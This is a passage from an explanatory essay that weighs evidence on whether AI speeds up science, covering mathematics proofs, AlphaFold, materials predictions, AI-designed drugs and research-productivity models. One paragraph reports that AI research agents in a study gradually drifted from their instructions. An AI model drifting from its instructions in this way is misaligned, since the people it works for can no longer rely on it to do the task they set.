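By then, the figures had spread. *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science*, an article in the Rockefeller University newsletter Natural Selections, cites a 39% increase in patent filings and a doubling of output among top scientists, from "another survey" of 1,018 materials scientists. These figures match the disowned paper's results. The article called the supposed experiment a survey and used it as evidence about chatbots, although the tool in the paper generated candidate materials, not text.

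People also used the paper to argue that AI would help the most expert researchers most, whereas earlier studies of office work had found the biggest gains among the least skilled. That argument could still be right, but both it and the broader claim that AI speeds up invention in industrial laboratories have lost their most impressive evidence. The remaining studies mostly rely on scientists' own estimates or compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

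### Discoveries in mathematics

Open mathematical problems allow a comparison between AI and people, since people have already tried to solve them and failed. By that standard, AI has clearly contributed to mathematical discovery, most famously with the Navier–Stokes proof. In October 2026, OpenAI also published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced that proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

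The count of 722 manuscripts is weak evidence of how much mathematics has sped up. Some problems stay open for decades because they are hard, and others because few people have tried them. If AI mostly solves neglected problems, mathematicians gain many results quickly but may not learn much from each. A company can also run its model on thousands of problems and publish only the successes, so the total doesn't show how often the model fails.

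Even so, these results are hard to dismiss, because mathematicians would not have produced hundreds of such proofs in a single month without AI. The doubts are more about how important the results are and how well people understand them than about whether AI produced them.

### Discoveries in other sciences

Outside mathematics, most claims that AI has sped up discovery rest on a comparison with how long people took or might have taken. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* reports Google's claim that its Co-Scientist system took two days to produce a hypothesis matching a mechanism that scientists at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. Those years included the experiments that showed the mechanism was real, so it would be fairer to compare the two days with the time the scientists took to think of the hypothesis, which was presumably a small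 part of the total.

In another case, the non-profit FutureHouse reported that its Robin system had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the laboratory experiments. Ripasudil is a reasonable candidate, but most candidates fail, and only trials in patients can show whether it works.

OpenAI had thousands of agents examine a dataset showing how switching off different genes affects cells across the mouse brain. Its team estimated that a comparable analysis would have taken people months to a year. The agents reproduced findings that human analysts had already made and suggested new ones for researchers to test. The blog Noahpinion counts this and similar announcements among its signs that science is speeding up, though it calls them minor and preliminary. Nearly all of these announcements come from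 the companies that built the systems.

Credit can be hard to assign even when a discovery is real. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times. If Claude drew on those findings, AI brought the discovery forward by much less than Anthropic implied, and perhaps not at all.

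Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, made a more direct comparison. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers by human researchers, kept the papers' findings off the web, and gave the questions to AI agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They reviewed the literature, coded, ran and debugged the experiments, and wrote a paper on each question.

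The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agents' versions on a six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents could do the engineering, but they misjudged what was good enough to publish, persisted with approaches that weren't working, and gradually drifted from their instructions. When a study's design turned out to have a weakness, they responded without much imagination.

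Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have been strict because they had their own answers to the same questions. But the result fits OpenAI's figures, in which agents do best at well-defined tasks such as monitoring. It also suggests why success on tasks that take hours doesn't guarantee success on projects that take months, which require someone to decide which tasks are worth doing.

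### Predicted proteins

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence, is probably AI's best-established contribution to natural science. Finding a shape used to require slow laboratory work, such as growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review by researchers at its developer, Google DeepMind, describes how scientists have used AlphaFold to speed up that laboratory work, design new proteins and study how proteins bind to each other. AlphaFold also led to AlphaMissense, a system that predicts which genetic variants cause disease.

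AlphaFold gives a confidence level with each prediction, and the review advises scientists to seek independent evidence before relying on the less certain ones. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) adds that structural biologists still have to verify the predicted shapes and work out what the proteins do. Many experimental scientists also find the tools hard to use because they have no training in computational biology.

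A long list of uses doesn't show how much research AlphaFold caused, because scientists might have done some of it anyway with other methods. A better test would compare proteins whose shapes scientists already knew in 2021, where a prediction added little, with proteins whose shapes were unknown, where it added a lot. If AlphaFold sped up research, the number of studies of proteins with unknown shapes should have grown faster after 2021 relative to studies of those with known shapes.

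Even this comparison could be misleading. Suppose scientists published 100 studies a year on each group before AlphaFold, and afterwards 120 on the unknown proteins and 80 on the known ones. Research on the unknown proteins would have grown by half relative to the rest, even though the total stayed at 200. AlphaFold would have changed what scientists studied without increasing how much they did. That could still be valuable, since there may have been more left to discover about the unknown proteins, but it wouldn't be a speed-up in the usual sense.

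### Predicted materials

Claims about new materials have held up less well. In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the predicted crystals contained rare radioactive elements, which makes them unlikely to be useful.

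In the same month, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, claimed that it had made about 40 new materials in 17 days. The targets came partly from such predictions. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials. For about two-thirds of the claimed materials, it had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the predicted material.

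Both assessments show that predictions can far outnumber discoveries, though they date from 2024 and newer systems may do better. If one in 10,000 of GNoME's 380,000 promising crystals proved useful, that would be 38 materials. This would be a real achievement, but researchers would first have to identify those 38 among all the candidates.

### Drugs in clinical trials

Clinical trials are a much harder test than citations or predictions, because they measure whether patients do better than a comparison group. Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, was an early success. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the drug. In a trial of 71 patients in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those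 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

The result is promising but weak, because the trial had fewer than 20 patients in each group and lasted only three months. Its main purpose was to test safety. Pulmonary fibrosis gets worse over years, so a larger and longer trial would have to show that the benefit lasts.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, got further. Its developers used physics simulations and machine learning to choose the molecule, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that the drug had succeeded in two large late-stage trials. Whether it counts as an AI discovery depends on the definition. Neither drug would count under LEAP's rule, which requires methods from after 2022, because both molecules existed before then.

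Individual successes can't show that AI has made drug research more productive, since ordinary methods also produce successful drugs. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) compared success rates instead. It found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% passed, close to the usual rate. Few drugs had got that far, so the second figure is especially uncertain.

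Suppose half of ordinary drugs pass the first phase and 12% eventually win approval. If AI raised the first-phase rate to 85% and changed nothing else, 20% would win approval, so the same number of trials would yield about 1.7 times as many drugs. That would be a useful gain, but far less than tenfold. The gain would require the extra drugs that pass the first phase to be as effective as the others. If AI mainly helps chemists avoid toxic molecules, it may not help with the more common problem of choosing a target that doesn't affect the disease.

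The drugs in these studies mostly came from AI systems that are now several years old. A drug designed with a 2026 model will probably not reach the market until the 2030s, so approvals can't yet show whether newer AI is better at finding drugs. Phase 2 trial results will come sooner, and a success rate well above 40% across several dozen drugs would be the first strong sign that AI has helped researchers choose better drugs to test in patients.

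## Why do past data leave the future pace open?

Even a complete record of past research effort and its results might not show how much a sudden rise in effort would speed up discovery. Effort and technology have both grown fairly steadily for decades, and more than one account of how research works can explain that growth. These accounts predict different results when effort jumps.

### Two explanations of the same history

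In the idea production function, λ measures the gain from more people working at once, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. When effort and technology both grow at constant percentage rates, past data can be used to estimate only the ratio *r* = λ/β, not λ or β separately.

Suppose effort has long grown by 4% a year and technology by 2%, so *r* is 0.5. One economist thinks λ is 1 and β is 2, while another thinks λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Both pairs of values fit the history perfectly. If effort then jumps tenfold, the first economist expects technology growth to rise initially to 20% a year. The second expects it to rise to only 6.3%, because a λ of 0.5 means growth is multiplied by the square root of 10, about 3.2.

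The formula for baseline years assumed that λ was 1. For other values, it becomes

*Y* = ln(1 + *m*^λ (*e*^(λ*gT*) − 1)) / (λ*g*)

where *m* is the multiple of the old trend's effort, *g* is the old growth rate of effort and *T* is the number of calendar years. The table uses *g* = 4% and *T* = 10, and *r* is 0.5 in every row.

| λ | β | Growth just after a tenfold jump | Baseline years in a decade of tenfold effort | Effort needed for a century in a decade |
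|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 44 | 109 times |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.3% | 27 | about 830 times |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.2% | 15 | about 690,000 times |

The last row is plausible. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates of λ and got an average of around 0.2. They found some evidence of publication bias, and the estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured effort by labour. The average is too uncertain to rule out a century of progress in a decade, but forecasters who assume that λ is 1 may be far too optimistic.

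### What could tell them apart?

To estimate λ and β separately, economists need periods when research effort and technology didn't move together. Erdil and colleagues found little such variation in American data from 1948 to 2014, where the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers was 0.974. They calculate that the 67 yearly figures carry only about as much information about the separate exponents as three independent observations would. They couldn't even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity, though few people believe that.

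The estimates for computer chess are clearer. Erdil and colleagues measured effort on Stockfish, a free chess program, by the number of tests its developers ran each day, which rose and fell a lot while the program improved. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, so ten times as much testing would make progress about 2.5 times as fast at first. They estimated *r* at about 0.8. Dividing the growth rate of the program's efficiency by that of effort would have given 2.4, nearly three times as much.

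Developers may also run more tests when improvements seem close, so that the prospect of progress causes the effort. Economists usually deal with this by looking for something that changes effort and affects progress only through that change, such as a budget cut made for unrelated reasons. Erdil and colleagues couldn't find anything suitable for chess.

An AI company could create such changes on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which they acknowledge would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both would be cheaper still, but this would again depend on people's guesses about their own productivity. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers say that AI companies have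 recently released useful data but could release much more. On present evidence, they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A limit that past data might not show

A value of λ that fits ordinary changes in effort might not hold for enormous ones. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than this limit has. If he's right, past data show little of the limit's effect.

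For example, suppose λ is 1 but research can't use more than 20 times the old trend's effort. This limit would have made no difference to past progress, but with it, a hundredfold rise in effort would bring 60 baseline years of progress in a decade instead of 98.

Better tools can raise the limit, so the future pace depends partly on how quickly they raise it. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it won't slow their work. If it rises more slowly, technology could still grow explosively, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research might make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

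Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In their simulation, growth became infinite within six years. They say bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough. But Trammell says that economists' growth models have so far left out the limit on how much work can be done in parallel, and almost nobody has measured it.

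He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. If ten agents make 3.2 times as much progress as one, λ is about 0.5 for that problem. Keeping the problem and the time fixed helps separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the effect of research getting harder as it advances.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a small case of the duplication such a test would measure. Three agents worked in parallel to improve the same software. A coordinating agent had proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters withheld its instructions from the three agents. All three then wrote code for the same missing feature, and none improved the score. The other two runs without instructions had similar overlap. The result also suggests that λ isn't fixed, since better coordination could raise it.

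### When papers become cheap

Estimates of the returns to research also assume that the measure of progress keeps the same relationship to actual discovery. Suppose a field has long published 1,000 papers a year, with about ten important results among them. AI makes papers easier to write, and the field now publishes 1,500 a year, with 11 important results. Someone using the old ratio would expect 15 and conclude that discovery had sped up by 50%, when it had sped up by 10%. Paper counts could also understate progress, if AI let scientists answer in one paper what used to take ten.

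Software engineering may already have this problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The two figures come from different groups, and the survey relies on workers' own estimates, but the gap is so large that lines of code are probably no longer a useful measure of productivity.

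Jedlička cites estimates that by September 2024, AI had helped write as much as 22% of published work in computer science and up to about 9% in mathematics. This makes it risky to compare the number of papers in 2026 with the number in 2020, though it doesn't prove that the papers contain less. Comparing scientists who use AI with scientists who don't wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because counting their papers still treats a paper that took little work as equal to one that took a lot.

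A list of problems chosen in advance is harder to distort, because publishing more papers doesn't in itself solve any of them. The Millennium problems are such a list, so the AI-assisted claims of autumn 2026 are a sign of real change, regardless of how many other papers people were publishing. But seven problems are too few to measure a rate, and they don't cover biology. Companies can also aim their systems at a famous list, so progress on it may be faster than elsewhere. A longer list of less famous problems, at many levels of difficulty, would make the rate easier to measure and be less of a target for companies.

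### Waiting for recognition

Scientists can take decades to agree that a discovery was important. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) measured the time between a discovery's publication and its Nobel Prize in *The Nobel Prize delay*.

| Field | Prizes within 10 years, before 1940 | Prizes within 10 years, after 1985 | Prizes after more than 20 years, before 1940 | Prizes after more than 20 years, after 1985 |
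|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

If the recent delays between discovery and prize in physics continue, only about 15% of the discoveries from 2026 that eventually win a prize will have won it by 2036, and about 40% by 2046. Anyone using prizes to check whether AI had sped up physics would have to wait at least twenty years for a reasonable answer.

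The growing delay is ambiguous. Becattini and colleagues think it suggests that breakthroughs in fundamental science are becoming rarer, because the delay has grown faster in physics than in medicine, and social changes should have affected both fields similarly. But the delay could also be growing because there are more breakthroughs than prizes. If physicists made 1.2 prize-worthy discoveries a year and the committee rewarded one, 20 would be waiting after a century, and the newest would wait about 20 years.

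Becattini and colleagues doubt this second explanation. They note that the committee has rewarded some recent discoveries quickly, such as graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), and argue that more breakthroughs should have brought more exceptional ones, comparable to relativity. Neither point is decisive, because a committee can reward an outstanding discovery before older ones, and it may take decades to recognise that a discovery was exceptional. So the delays could come from science either slowing down or speeding up.

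How soon a discovery is recognized also depends on its kind. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) found that the Nobel committees took more than twice as long to reward discoveries of things that scientists observed before explaining them as discoveries of things that scientists predicted before observing them. If AI led to more predicted discoveries, prizes could come sooner even if scientists made no more discoveries overall.

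A partial solution is to compare discoveries at the same age. For example, researchers could count the 2026 results that other laboratories had confirmed and used by 2031, and compare that number with the count for 2016 results by 2021. Citations are a less reliable measure because they partly follow recognition. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) found that winning a prize brings a scientist more citations, an effect absent among nominees, whose names the committee doesn't make public.

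### A few discoveries can dominate

A hypothetical field makes ten ordinary findings a year, worth 1 unit each, and on average one great discovery a decade, worth 300 units. Great discoveries then account for three-quarters of the value, and the long-run average is 40 units a year. But a five-year period averages 10 units a year without a great discovery and 70 with one, so no five-year period comes close to the long-run average.

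If great discoveries arrive at random, about once a decade on average, there is a 61% chance of none in five years. If AI doubled that rate, the chance would still be 37%. Five years without a great discovery would therefore be only weak evidence that AI hadn't helped, and exactly one in that time would be even weaker evidence that it had.

The chess data include a jump of this kind. In 2020, Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions, and its efficiency rose abruptly. Erdil and colleagues tested whether effort mattered by fitting two models to the first 80% of the data and seeing which better predicted the rest. They chose 80% so that the jump would be in the data used for fitting. Otherwise, the result would have depended mainly on which model gave large surprises a higher probability.

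Combining many fields gives a more reliable average. Over five years, twenty fields like the one above would produce on average about 10 great discoveries without AI, and about 20 if AI doubled the rate. Combining fields helps less if the discoveries depend on each other, for example because one new instrument makes several of them possible.

### How many attempts failed?

Suppose an AI company announces 20 solved problems one year and 40 the next, without saying how many it tried. If it tried 1,000 problems in the first year and 10,000 in the second, its success rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which would suggest poor returns to effort. If it tried 1,000 in both years, its success rate doubled, which would suggest a much better system.

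Some researchers now report what didn't work. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes AI agents that ran more than 220 experiments on two machine-learning systems. On one system, 18% of more than 60 runs were wasted, and each run took between 9 and 19 hours. The paper estimates that the agents saved about eight weeks of an engineer's time. But part of that estimate is the time engineers would have needed to run the same experiments, and they might have chosen fewer and better ones. The paper also acknowledges that it didn't test the parts of its system in a controlled comparison, so gains it credits to them may have come from the growing number of runs.

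The time each step takes can show where the bottleneck is. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent several weeks trying to improve the design of an AI model. About 90% of that time went to waiting for computers or training models. Even if the agent had done all its thinking and coding instantly, the work would have gone only about 1.1 times as fast.

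The agent's research changed noticeably partway through, when it gained access to the scientific literature. But at about the same time, it also gained permission to edit code, and its instructions changed to encourage new ideas. With only one agent working on one problem, there's no way to tell which of these changes mattered.

Staggered access to a tool would help separate such causes. A funder could randomly choose half of 40 laboratories to receive an AI system in January and give it to the rest in July. If output had risen by 15% in the first group by July and by 5% in the second, the AI would account for about 10 percentage points, because anything that affected both groups would cancel out. The second group should catch up after July, which would provide another test. The MIT study described a sound design of this kind, but there was a problem with its data.

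Even a good trial of this kind measures the advantage to the laboratories that get the tool first, which may differ from the gain to science. If those laboratories make discoveries that others would have made a few months later, the trial will overestimate how much AI adds to science.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of rapid discovery can attract funding that makes rapid discovery more likely. Suppose a cure has a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 with current funding and a 50% chance with twice as much. Investors will double the funding if a respected forecaster says 50%, but leave it unchanged if she says 20%. Either forecast would be well calibrated, so the outcome couldn't show which one she should have made.

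A forecast can also prove wrong because people act on it. A government that expects AI to produce cures soon might cut its spending on laboratories, creating a bottleneck that delays the cures. A forecast of dangerous progress might lead to rules that slow that progress. Even a rumour can redirect research, as OpenAI says one did before its Navier–Stokes proof.

Past data are also harder to use because research effort has always depended partly on what people expected. Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate forecasts for different levels of funding and regulation. Researchers could then score the forecast whose conditions occurred, although the others would remain untested.

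Short-range forecasts leave people less time to react, but forecasters can link them to long-range ones. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of passing some milestone in drug research by 2028. She thinks a century of medical progress by 2040 has a 30% chance if that happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which makes 10% overall (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). In 2028, her readers could replace the 10% with either 30% or 5%, and they would have one more result for judging her short-range forecasts. But a good record on milestones wouldn't show that she was right about how much the milestones would affect later progress, and nobody could check the 30% or the 5% until 2040.
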